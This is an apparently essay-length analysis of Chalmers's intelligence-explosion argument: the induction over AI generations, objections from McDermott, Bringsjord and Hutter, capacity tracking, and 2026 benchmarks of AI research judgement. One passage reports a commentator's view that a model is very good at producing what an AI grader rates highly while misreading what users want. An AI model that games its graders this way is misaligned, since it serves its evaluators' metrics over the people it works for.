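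AI systems have so far improved themselves only modestly without retraining. Models that criticize and revise their own answers stop improving them after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often make them worse. Some systems rewrite the code that surrounds the model, but even the most sophisticated, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, depend on tests that people supply.

But a system can have a description of itself without understanding how it works. Von Neumann's machine copies its own description without interpreting it. An AI with access to a laboratory's computers could likewise have its own weights, training code and data without knowing why the weights work. It could still change the training code, train a new version and test it, as the engineers do now, without having to predict what the new version would do.

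Yampolskiy raises a related difficulty: people have access to their own source code, DNA, and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. He adds that nobody knows how far above human ability an AI would have to be to understand itself. But people would have to wait about twenty years to see how a change to their DNA affected an adult mind, and they have strong moral reasons not to try. By contrast, software can be copied and quickly modified, which Yampolskiy himself lists among its advantages.

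Retraining would still take a lot of computation. *Physics of Language Models* reports that if a model lacks basic reasoning skills when its main training ends, a short later stage does not supply them, and that adjusting all the weights also fails unless it takes about as long as the original training. An opaque system would therefore probably improve mainly by building successors rather than by altering itself as it runs. That is enough for Chalmers, because his argument for the third premise describes one system creating another. The second premise does not require the AI to take part, since people can do the retraining. At one full attempt a year, they would have time for twenty or more.

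## The third premise: from better than human to far better

The first AI+ may be only slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent person. According to the amplification premise, AI++ will follow within decades and be as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. People could do all the work of improving machines up to AI+. After that, Chalmers relies on each machine to design a more intelligent one, and he argues by mathematical induction that the series reaches AI++. An induction shows that something is true of the first item in a series, and that whenever it is true of one item it is true of the next.

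### The induction, step by step

Chalmers calls the first AI+ "AI₁" and its creator, human or machine, "AI₀". The gap in intelligence between them is δ, and one system counts as "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. AI₂ is then a system that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁. AI₃ stands in the same relation to AI₂, and so on. The argument runs:

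1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every *n* above zero, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

Line 1 is true by definition, since "AI₁" is only a name for the first AI+. Line 3 is close to arithmetic, because steps that never fall below a fixed size eventually add up to more than any finite distance. Line 2 is the hard one, and Chalmers derives it from three claims:

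- AIₙ₋₁ created AIₙ, which is more intelligent than its creator. This is a definition.
- Absent defeaters, AIₙ will use whatever capacity it has to create intelligent systems. This follows from the definition of a defeater.
- If AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create. This is a substantive claim, which could be false.

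Suppose AI₀ scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and AI₁ scores 110, so δ is 10. AI₀ created AI₁, so the best system AI₀ can create scores at least 110. AI₁ is 10 points ahead of AI₀, so by the substantive claim it can create a system at least 10 points better than AI₀'s best, with a score of at least 120. Absent defeaters, it creates such a system, AI₂. By the same reasoning, AI₂ then creates an AI₃ that scores at least 130.

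The substantive claim is a form of the proportionality thesis, but the argument has an earlier problem, because Chalmers writes as if AI₀ were a single system. The creator of the first AI+ will probably be a laboratory with hundreds of engineers. A machine slightly more intelligent than any one of them may still be worse at designing machines than all of them together. So if AI₀ is the whole laboratory, the first AI+ may not be more intelligent than its creator. The obvious remedy is to run many copies of the machine, which is easy if there are enough computers. The induction then concerns teams of machines, and δ is the gap between one team and the next.

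The reasoning doesn't require AI₁ to be above human level. Chalmers notes that a much less intelligent system would lead to AI, AI+ and AI++ in the same way if it could design a significantly better system, which could then do the same, without anyone having to build a human-level machine first. His theoretical example is AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody had implemented one when Chalmers wrote. He thought people were the clearest case of a system able to start such a series, and that less intelligent systems might not be able to.

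### Forty-nine generations, or none

In a refinement of the argument, Chalmers treats δ as a ratio instead of a difference, and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, for which he suggests 100. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, reaching that level takes log 100 / log 1.1, or 48.3, generations, so the forty-ninth machine is the first to exceed it.

The change from differences to ratios makes the claim stronger. With a fixed difference of 10 points, a series that starts at 100 needs 990 generations to reach 10,000. With a fixed ratio of 1.1, it needs only 49, but the gains have to grow from 10 points in the first generation to about 970 in the last.

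Chalmers leaves "soon after" out of the induction and supports it separately by appealing to faster hardware. At one point he imagines each generation of machines being twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, so the forty-ninth would run about 560 trillion times as fast as AI₀. His premise doesn't require such a large speedup. If "within decades" means fifty years, 49 generations can take about a year each, which might be enough time to train a large model from scratch and test it.

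The machines may never reach AI++ if each gain is smaller than the last. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Successive machines would be 1.10, 1.155, 1.184 and 1.199 times as intelligent as AI₀, and no later machine would get past about 1.21. If AI₀ was as intelligent as the best human, every later machine would be AI+, but none would come near AI++.

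Halving is a steep decline, and other patterns give very different results:

| Gain in each generation | Where the series levels off | Generations to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | Never | 49 |
| 10%, then each gain is 98% of the last | About 130 times the start | 144 |
| 10%, then each gain is 90% of the last | About 2.65 times | Never gets there |
| 10%, then each gain is half the last | About 1.21 times | Never gets there |
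| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the generation number) | Never | About 6 × 10¹⁹ |

Diminishing returns therefore don't always prevent AI++. If each gain is only slightly smaller than the last, the series can still grow more than a hundredfold before it levels off. But a series with no upper limit can grow too slowly to support Chalmers's argument. At one generation a year, the series in the last row would take billions of times the present age of the universe to grow that much.

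### McDermott's shrinking increases

McDermott objected to the induction on the grounds that intelligence could keep increasing and still level off. In the passage Chalmers quotes in the Reply, McDermott calls the argument unsound because increases "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit".

This is a sound objection to Good's original passage. Good says that an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines", but he doesn't say how much better. In the endless series that levels off at 1.21, every machine does design a better one. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom Yampolskiy (2015) quotes beside Good, predicted "a rapid evolutionary process" once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. He doesn't give the size of the improvements in the quoted sentence either.

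Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require each AIₙ₊₁ to be more intelligent than AIₙ by at least the same positive margin, δ. If AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀ and then builds a system only 5% more intelligent than itself, that system isn't an AI₂. McDermott's series therefore contains no endless sequence of AIₙ, so it doesn't show that such a sequence could fall short of AI++.

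That is correct, but it helps Chalmers less than it seems to. McDermott's series is no counterexample to line 3, but if real machines behaved that way, line 2 would be false, because AI₁ would exist and no defeater would intervene, yet there would never be an AI₂. Defining what counts as an AI₂ doesn't make AI₁ able to build one. The size of δ comes from the single step from AI₀ to AI₁, and a large first step doesn't guarantee that a second one as large is possible.

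Chalmers accepts that someone could question line 2, but says McDermott's formal point gives no reason to. This is fair, since describing a converging series is not evidence that machines would follow it. Neither McDermott nor Chalmers can settle by logic whether machines' successive gains would stay above some floor. Awret reports that Aleksander also expected a problem here, because increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design.

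The floor could be lower than 10%. If the gains never fell below 1%, a hundredfold increase could take 463 generations, and fitting them into fifty years would leave about 39 days for each. A smaller δ is more plausible, but it leaves the machines much less time per generation.

McDermott also objects that every method of improvement runs out. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods, so the series need not stop when one runs out. This explains how the gains could stay large, but it isn't evidence that they would, because later methods might be harder to find.

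### The problem of scale

Saying that one machine is 10% more intelligent than another assumes a scale with a true zero, like length or weight. IQ isn't such a scale, because its points depend on how a person compares with other people. Someone with an IQ of 110 therefore isn't 10% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

Chalmers acknowledged that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Suppose that four successive machines score 100, 110, 120 and 130. Each scores 10 points more than its maker, so line 2 is true so far. If we take the logarithm of each score, the same machines score 2.000, 2.041, 2.079 and 2.114, with gains of 0.041, 0.038 and 0.035. The first gain sets δ, and the second is already smaller than δ, so line 2 is false on this measure.

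Rescaling can also make a series satisfy line 2 when it ought to fail. If the machines that level off at 1.21 times their starting point are scored by generation number, every machine is exactly one point ahead of its maker, and line 2 holds forever. But the new scores don't make any machine more capable. If AI++ still means a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, line 3 is now false, because the machines never reach that level, however many points they score.

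Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with our ordinary judgements of intelligence for the conclusion to mean what it seems to mean. This excludes generation numbers, but it is less helpful for choosing between more natural scales, because ordinary judgement is vague about how far apart levels of intelligence are. Suppose that a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent person 1,000. If AI++ must exceed the person by as many points as the person exceeds the mouse, it begins at 1,999, which takes eight generations of 10% improvement. If it must exceed the person by the same ratio, it begins at a million, which takes 73. Awret's summary of the argument replaces Chalmers's mouse with an ant. If an ant scored 0.01, the points requirement would still take eight generations, but the ratio requirement would take 121.

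The refinement that makes δ a ratio and AI++ a fixed multiple answers the objection to line 3 that increases of δ might never add up to the gap between AI+ and AI++. If every machine is at least 10% more intelligent than its maker, enough generations will produce a hundredfold increase. But Chalmers must also claim that a hundredfold increase on the measure in question is enough for what people would reasonably call superintelligence. Whether such a measure exists, and whether gains on it would continue, are separate questions. Chalmers's alternative is to drop the single measure and restate the argument in terms of particular abilities, such as programming.

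### A narrower claim

Two more repairs address doubts that proportionality holds for all possible systems or continues to infinity. Chalmers shares these doubts, and his argument requires neither claim.

Chalmers can restrict line 2 to systems with some property, φ. The argument then requires only that people can produce an AI+ with φ, and that any AIₙ with φ can produce an AIₙ₊₁ with φ. For example, brain emulations might lack φ while some kind of trained neural network has it. The series would then continue through the networks, so the argument would still hold if emulations failed to improve.

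The restriction helps only if someone specifies φ. If φ meant only "able to begin an unbroken series of significantly better machines", the claim about successors would be true by definition, and the only doubt would be whether people can build a machine with φ. A useful φ would be a property that engineers could recognize before they knew how the series turned out, such as a type of architecture.

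Chalmers can also fix a value of δ and limit the number of generations to fewer than *k*, for which he suggests 100. The machines may then eventually stop improving, as physics presumably requires, so long as they reach AI++ first. A hundredfold increase in about a hundred generations requires gains of at least 4.7% each, so a δ of 1% would be too small.

With a limited number of generations, the argument becomes a long chain of separate steps rather than an induction over all numbers. At a 10% gain per generation, 48 steps remain after AI₁. If each had an independent 99% chance of success, all 48 would succeed about 62% of the time. At 95% per step, they would all succeed about 9% of the time. The steps would not be independent, since whatever made the first twenty work would probably help with the twenty-first. But a reader who finds each step likely could still reasonably doubt that all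 48 would succeed.

### Bringsjord's classes of machine

McDermott allowed that machines might improve for a while, but Bringsjord denies that they can build anything more intelligent than themselves, unless "more intelligent" just means faster. In a 2022 podcast interview, Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, he calls the singularity "a mathematical impossibility", because a machine at one level can't create a machine at another.

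Each level is a class of machines defined by what they can compute. In his reply to Bringsjord's commentary, Chalmers uses M2 for the class of Turing machines, which are idealized computers with unlimited memory that follow a finite list of rules. Given enough time and memory, an ordinary computer can do anything they can. M3 machines could solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as the halting problem of determining, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

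Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no program can tell, in every case, whether a program will eventually stop. If one could, someone could write a second program that applies the first to its own code and does the opposite of what the first predicts, running for ever if it is predicted to stop and stopping if it is predicted to run for ever. The first program would be wrong about the second, so no such first program can exist.

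It follows that an M2 machine can't write a program that lifts it into M3. If it could write a program that solved the halting problem, it could solve the halting problem itself by writing and running that program. Bringsjord says that if machines could escape their limits by creating smarter ones, theorems about those limits would be meaningless. He concludes that machines can only become faster, and he doesn't think speed is intelligence, since nobody admires Aristotle for having worked quickly.

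Chalmers agrees about speed. His main reply is that intelligence varies enormously within one class, from mice to Einstein, so there may be plenty of room for AI+ and AI++ within M2.

Bringsjord overlooks that a machine could have better algorithms without being faster or belonging to a higher class. One chess program can beat another every time on the same computer because it searches more selectively. Elsewhere in the Mind Matters News interview, Bringsjord complains of a "hardware fetish" and says that finding the right processes is harder than running them quickly. If so, a machine that was better at finding them could make the kind of progress he says is impossible.

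Chalmers also questions the claim that an M2 machine could never create an M3 machine. The theorem covers only what a computer can do with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, an AI might observe them and issue computable instructions for building a device that uses them. Similarly, no program can generate truly random numbers by itself, but a program could direct a robot to put a radioactive source next to a detector. This comparison shows only that a program can direct the building of a device that does something the program cannot compute. A random source would not solve the halting problem, and no known natural process would.

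Bringsjord also argued that people are in M3 while AI is confined to M2, so AI could never even equal us. This is an objection to the equivalence premise, and Chalmers finds little reason to accept that people are in M3. Bringsjord gave no argument for that claim in the symposium, and elsewhere he relied on a Lucas-style argument from Gödel's theorem. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of one side of a planned debate book with Bringsjord on the other side, points out that no proof that cognition is beyond computation has been generally accepted the way the halting proof has.

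In the interview Bringsjord argues from mathematics. He says that people reason about infinite sets but an infinite object can't go into an algorithm, and he challenges his opponents to produce the algorithm that would let AI contribute to mathematics. But mathematicians' proofs about infinite sets are finite strings of symbols, which ordinary computers can check. By 2026 AI systems were also finding such proofs, including the one about the Navier–Stokes equations. This removes much of the reason for thinking that mathematics requires anything beyond M2, though it doesn't establish that people are in M2.

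Finally, suppose that people are in M3. If people are natural systems, something in nature must make this possible, and Chalmers sees no obvious reason why engineers couldn't use the same thing in a machine. He gave Penrose a similar answer about quantum processes. Bringsjord also needs the premise that people have only M2 resources for creating AI, and Chalmers says Bringsjord doesn't argue for it. This premise is especially hard to believe if people are in M3 themselves.

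### Why there has been no teaching explosion

At Berkeley, a teacher offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. If a superteacher could train even better teachers, and they could do the same, there would be a teaching explosion. The parody is a better test of the induction than Bringsjord's theorem, because it has the same form as Good's argument and a conclusion hardly anyone believes.

Even if we can't train a superteacher, a teacher who is 10% better than any before might appear through talent or luck. The argument's definitions would still apply, and so would its clause about defeaters, since good teachers are usually willing to teach. The argument fails at its substantive claim, that a teacher who is 10% better than another can produce pupils who are 10% better than the other's. Chalmers thinks this is arguably false even in ordinary cases, and that in extraordinary cases the limits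 of the brain may make diminishing returns inevitable.

A simple model shows how badly it can fail. Suppose ordinary teachers score 100, and their pupils become teachers who also score 100. Suppose too that pupils inherit only half of any advantage their teacher has, because the rest of their skill depends on their own brains and experience. The exceptional teacher, who scores 110, trains teachers who score 105. They train teachers who score 102.5, and the scores keep falling towards 100. This is worse than the series that levels off at 1.21, in which each machine is better than its maker. If pupils inherited nine-tenths of the advantage, the scores would still fall, but more slowly.

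A teacher works with a student's brain that genes and childhood have already shaped. An AI that designs its successor can change the size of the network, the learning algorithm and the training data, so it controls much more of the result. That is a good reason to expect machines to do better than teachers. The reason would be weaker if each new machine also depended heavily on things that a more intelligent designer could not improve, such as the supply of chips or the time that experiments take.

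## The argument without a single measure of intelligence

Each step of the induction compares one machine's intelligence with another's, as if intelligence were a single quantity like weight. Many researchers think something close to this is true of people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists often explain this pattern by a general intelligence they call *g*. Chalmers notes that others disagree, among them the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argues that *g* is a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real, the correlations behind it come from human brains, and machines need not share them; a pocket calculator, for example, is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

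In the symposium, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure would at least capture something people care about, so it would matter a great deal if that exploded. He added that the argument might also work with a less human-centred measure. (He counts the philosopher Jesse Prinz as another mild sceptic, but the objections of Prinz's that he answers concern catastrophe, not measurement.)

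The reply to Dennett explains why people should care about the conclusion, but not why they should believe it. In the original argument, intelligence has to both drive the process and be what people care about. A measure could capture what people value but miss whatever makes a machine good at designing other machines, and then nothing would drive the explosion.

After hearing Chalmers speak at the City University of New York, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. He wrote that nobody could tell the three apart without a way to measure intelligence. When the audience pressed the point, Chalmers said he needed only a quantity "G" connected with various cognitive capacities. Pigliucci objected that Chalmers had specified none of the quantity, the capacities or the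 connection. In the published paper, Chalmers defines the three levels by comparison with people and defines the connection exactly, which answers part of the complaint. He still doesn't say what G is, beyond suggesting candidates such as programming ability.

### G, H and G′

Chalmers replaces the single measure of intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is a capacity people care about, and it must rise with G. If people can create a system with more G than their own, then absent defeaters both G and H will explode. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning, and the argument does not require either to count as intelligence.

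To make this precise, he treats G and H as functions that give every system a positive number, with higher numbers for systems that have more of the capacity. He then defines three terms:

- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever one system has more G than another, it has more H by at least the same ratio. In symbols, if G(*a*) > G(*b*), then H(*a*)/H(*b*) ≥ G(*a*)/G(*b*).
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system has more H than that.
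- G′(*x*) is the highest level of G that *x* can give to a system it creates.

If G is programming ability, G′ measures how good a programmer a system can build. G is self-amplifying relative to people if people can build a system with more G than they have and G strictly tracks G′ in all systems "downstream" from people. A system is downstream if a chain of creations leads from people to it, with G rising at every step. The requirement that G strictly track G′ is the proportionality thesis, with G in place of intelligence.

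The proof is short. Let AI₀ be people, and let AI₁ be a system they can create that has more G than they do. Call the ratio between the two δ, so that δ = G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. By strict tracking, AI₁ is ahead of people in design ability by at least the same ratio:

G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀)

People can create AI₁, so the best system they can create has at least as much G as AI₁. That is, G′(AI₀) ≥ G(AI₁), and therefore

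G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁)

So AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times as much G as it has itself. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to every later system, so if each one uses its capacity,

G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀)

Since δ is greater than 1, the series eventually passes any level of G. Loose tracking means that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it, so the series eventually reaches any level of H too.

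### AI research and medicine

Suppose G is skill at AI research and H is skill at medicine. AI research is a natural choice for G because it creates AI systems, and researchers have begun to measure skill at it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with human experts on eight open-ended research problems. Each model or person tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same AI agent wrote the code for all of them. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the compute counts as twice as good. On this scale, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

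This is the kind of scale Chalmers needs, because "twice as good" has a definite meaning on it. But whether G seems to have begun to take off still depends on the choice of scale. The leading models' skill, measured by the computing they save, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by their final scores on the same problems, it has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

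Now give the best human teams a score of 1 in both AI research and medicine, and let G rise by 10% in each generation, so that it reaches 100 after 49 generations. What happens to medicine depends on how H is related to G:

| Relation of H to G | H when G reaches 100 | Generations until H reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| H = G | 100 | 49 |
| H = √G | 10 | 97 |
| H = 1 + log₁₀ G | 3 | 2,392 |
| H = 3 − 2/G | 2.98 | Never gets there |

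G loosely tracks H in every row but the last, where H keeps rising but never reaches 3. The last row does fit Chalmers's informal description of loose tracking, which requires only that a large enough increase in G always produce some small increase in H, but it does not meet his definition. Yet the last two rows are almost identical when G reaches 100, and 2,392 generations would not fit into the decades he allows. The argument supports an interesting conclusion only if H rises fairly steeply with G, as well as without limit. Chalmers partly allows for this when he limits the number of generations. In his example, a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, which takes 73 generations at 10% per generation.

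Medicine might resemble any of these rows. A better AI researcher can build a system that learns more from the same medical records, but the records don't contain everything doctors need to know. For example, to find out whether a new drug prevents strokes over ten years, somebody may have to give it to patients and wait ten years.

### Science, wisdom and happiness

Chalmers uses the term "correlation obstacle" for the possibility that G explodes but the capacities people care about don't. Machines might become vastly better at programming without getting better at solving scientific or social problems, or at making war or peace. Few of the capacities people care about are self-amplifying, so whether the others would explode depends on their connection with one that is.

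He finds the connection more plausible for science than for happiness. Theoretical science looks especially promising, since much of it is calculation. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, cites a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under three dollars. But the test supplied the problems, and their answers could be checked. Scientists also have to decide which problems are worth working on, and they often have to wait for experiments.

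Wisdom is a harder case, because Chalmers suggested that intelligence might correlate less well with it than with the capacity to calculate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar split in a current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which he says can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, though he says most of the feedback from other users has been negative too. He also says the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If training rewards whatever graders can detect, a capacity they detect poorly may fall behind.

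There seems to be no reason why a better designer should be happier. For cases like this, Chalmers weakens his requirement so that G has to track only H′, the ability to create systems that have H, and not H itself. For example, an unhappy machine might be good at creating happy ones. These could be its successors or a side branch of systems that design nothing.

The weaker requirement is easier to satisfy, but if G tracks only H′, then H will not rise unless the designers want it to. Chalmers mentions this condition, but he doesn't discuss a second one, which is that the designers must be able to tell when they have succeeded. That is often possible in medicine, because doctors can observe whether patients recover. It is much harder with wisdom, since people disagree about who is wise. Behaviour may not be enough to judge happiness, because a system trained to say that it is happy will say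 so whether or not it is. Chalmers could stipulate that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, but the same stipulation about happiness would leave out the part that people care about.

As with proportionality, Chalmers needs the correlations to hold in only one type of system that can create more of its own type. He calls how strong they are a "substantive open question" and suspects that enough capacities will rise together to make an explosion interesting. His suspicion seems reasonable for capacities like theoretical physics, where success is easy to check, but much less certain for wisdom.

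### Hutter on what would be growing

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis but says that it "cleverly circumvents" the question of what intelligence is. We could know that some capacities would explode without knowing what the resulting society would be like, or whether anyone would notice. Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world and considers how more computing power would affect that society.

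If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, except that the real world seems to slow down if they can see it. If it adds more minds, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of minds involved in a decision and its quality. If the power speeds up only the minds, they have longer to think about each observation. Their decisions should improve, but perhaps only up to a limit that depends on how much information they have.

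Outsiders could record the society and play it back in slow motion, until it became too fast for their equipment. An efficient society would also compress its information, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Hutter therefore doubts that outsiders would still recognize what they saw as intelligent. If the society grew by turning more matter into computers, outsiders would compete with it for resources and lose.

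Chalmers was more inclined to think that both groups would notice something. Insiders could probably compare themselves with some process that had not sped up, and better algorithms would change the way they thought as well as the speed. Outsiders would probably feel some effects, though he agreed that they were unlikely to observe the whole process.

An intelligence explosion would still be real if nobody noticed it. But Chalmers measures intelligence by outputs, and people can't grade outputs that look like noise to them. They could judge a society that produced such outputs only by effects they understood, such as a cure for a disease, and they would then be measuring H.

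### If intelligence has a maximum

Unlike Chalmers, Hutter offers a definition. He and the AI researcher Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A system's score, written Υ (upsilon), is its expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler ones counting for more. The definition is a good answer to Dennett because it doesn't mention people, but it doesn't remove the correlation obstacle, since a system could raise its average score without getting any better at medicine.

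Υ lies between 0 and 1. AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer can run, has the highest score, and Hutter notes that at face value a maximum makes an intelligence explosion impossible. He illustrates this with games. In a world that contained only noughts and crosses, a player could learn a perfect strategy, and extra speed would not make it play more intelligently. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but this would take far too much computing, so players can only get closer to it.

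A change of scale can make the approach to a maximum look like an explosion. Suppose a chess program's intelligence *I* rises steadily towards 1. Measured as 1/(1 − *I*), it goes from 10 at *I* = 0.9 to 1,000 at *I* = 0.999, and then to infinity. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because the program at 0.999 plays only slightly better. But he adds that a tiny lead in Υ might decide which of two advanced agents survives. In that case, a small gain in intelligence would bring a huge gain in a capacity people care about, such as power.

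Whether this scale leaves room for AI++ depends on how high people score. If AI++ means a hundred times the human score, it would exceed the maximum of 1 if people score above 0.01. Hutter doubts that people are near the maximum but can't rule it out. A maximum is compatible with Chalmers's limited version of the argument, which requires growth only as far as AI++, but he still needs a measure on which AI++ is possible.

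### Where the models of 2026 belong

The leading models of 2026 are hard to place on any single scale. GPT-6 Astra solved physics problems and matched or beat people in ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts players in unfamiliar environments and counts their actions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected people to keep their advantage. Yet models have done badly at a task that many junior researchers handle reasonably well.

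That task comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). A model reads two proposals for research on AI safety and has to pick the better one. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers would agree with that researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. No other model in the comparison did clearly better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

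With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5's score of 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. If all nineteen models had been guessing independently, the chance that at least one would score 60% would be roughly 40%. Still, Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and by the same amount in a second version of the test, which suggests that it was doing more than guessing.

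Some of the models' errors came from how they read the prompt. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

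The human figure is uncertain too. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either people or models could form a considered opinion in that time.

Dennett's objection applies to this test, because a model can score well only by agreeing with people. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points wherever they were wrong, but that can't explain scores near 50%. If the researchers were right about three pairs in four, a perfect judge would score 75%. So either the models lack this kind of judgement, at least in the form the test requires, or the researchers' choices have little to do with which proposals are better.

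None of this shows that the models fall short of AI in Chalmers's sense, which requires only the intelligence of an average person. An average person would probably also score about 50%. The result does bear on AI+, but whether a model qualifies as AI+ depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose that the best human scores 1 in both physics and research judgement, and a model scores 3 in physics and 0.5 in judgement. Neither counting the two equally nor counting judgement five times as much as physics is obviously wrong, but the first gives the model an average of 1.75, well above the best human, and the second gives it about 0.92, just below.

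Combining many tests into an index also requires choosing weights, and a high rank on the index may be a poor guide to how well a system does a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

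The weights don't matter when one system is better than another at everything. People are so far ahead of mice in nearly all intellectual work that hardly any weighting would rank mice higher. AI++ might therefore be easier to recognize than AI+, provided that it was far better than people at everything. A machine that was a million times better than people at mathematics but worse than a good editor at judging a manuscript would have no clear place on the scale, however much it changed the world.

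Using G and H, Chalmers can make the argument without a single scale of intelligence, but AI research itself requires several abilities. Sherburn defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* tests only the last two, on problems that people have already picked. The test of choosing between safety proposals is closer to a test of picking problems, though the two tests cover different research and mostly different models. Picking problems matters because efficient experiments on a worthless problem don't produce a better AI. Chalmers allows for two capacities that are "jointly self-amplifying", where high levels of both lead to higher levels of each, but then both have to keep growing. If people kept picking the problems, people and machines would build each new generation of AI together, and only the machines would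 be improving.

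## The proportionality thesis and the case against it

The amplification premise rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence, or at least increases of a certain sort, always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In the Reply, Chalmers limits the thesis to a certain class of systems and says that if one such system is ahead of another by δ, the best system it can design is also ahead of the other's best by δ.

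The version with ratios is easier to test. Let *I*(*x*) be the intelligence of a system *x*, and *D*(*x*) the intelligence of the best system that *x* can design. Whenever *b* is *r* times as intelligent as *a*, with *r* greater than 1, the thesis requires that

*D*(*b*) ≥ *r* × *D*(*a*)

If design capacity *D* rises as some power *p* of intelligence *I*, the thesis is true when *p* is at least 1 and false otherwise. With *p* at 0.5, a designer who is 10% more intelligent can build a system only about 5% better. A *p* slightly below 1 does not necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion, because gains that shrink slowly enough can still add up to a hundredfold increase.

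Chalmers names three ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, so that at some point even a better designer could not design anything more intelligent. Returns may diminish, so that each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one. Or intelligence may not bring skill in design. A machine could surpass everyone at proving theorems and drafting contracts and still be no better than its makers at choosing a training method.

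### Turing and the average person

Chalmers sees little reason to expect an upper limit near the human level. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he answers the objection in only a few sentences. If anything, he writes, a 10% increase in the relevant capacities is likely to produce intellectual breakthroughs, and so a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average human. He considers the difference in their design capacities relatively small, yet it led to a large difference in what they designed, that between "a computer and nothing of importance". He adds that even if returns do diminish, a modest gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together have some of the effects of an explosion.

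Chalmers also relies on hill-leaping, in which a designer moves directly to a very different design. This gives the designer more options than making small improvements, which may run out. But the designer has to recognize that the distant design is good or else test it, and testing an entirely new design may require a long and expensive training run. More intelligent designers could presumably recognize good designs that are more distant, but whether this ability would grow in proportion to their intelligence is the question the proportionality thesis was supposed to settle.

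In 2012 Chalmers wrote that it was "a mild disappointment that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis". He thought his arguments might succeed or fail largely on this thesis and on what the range of possible minds is like, and he admitted he had no conclusive argument about either.

### The growth that Thorstad disputes

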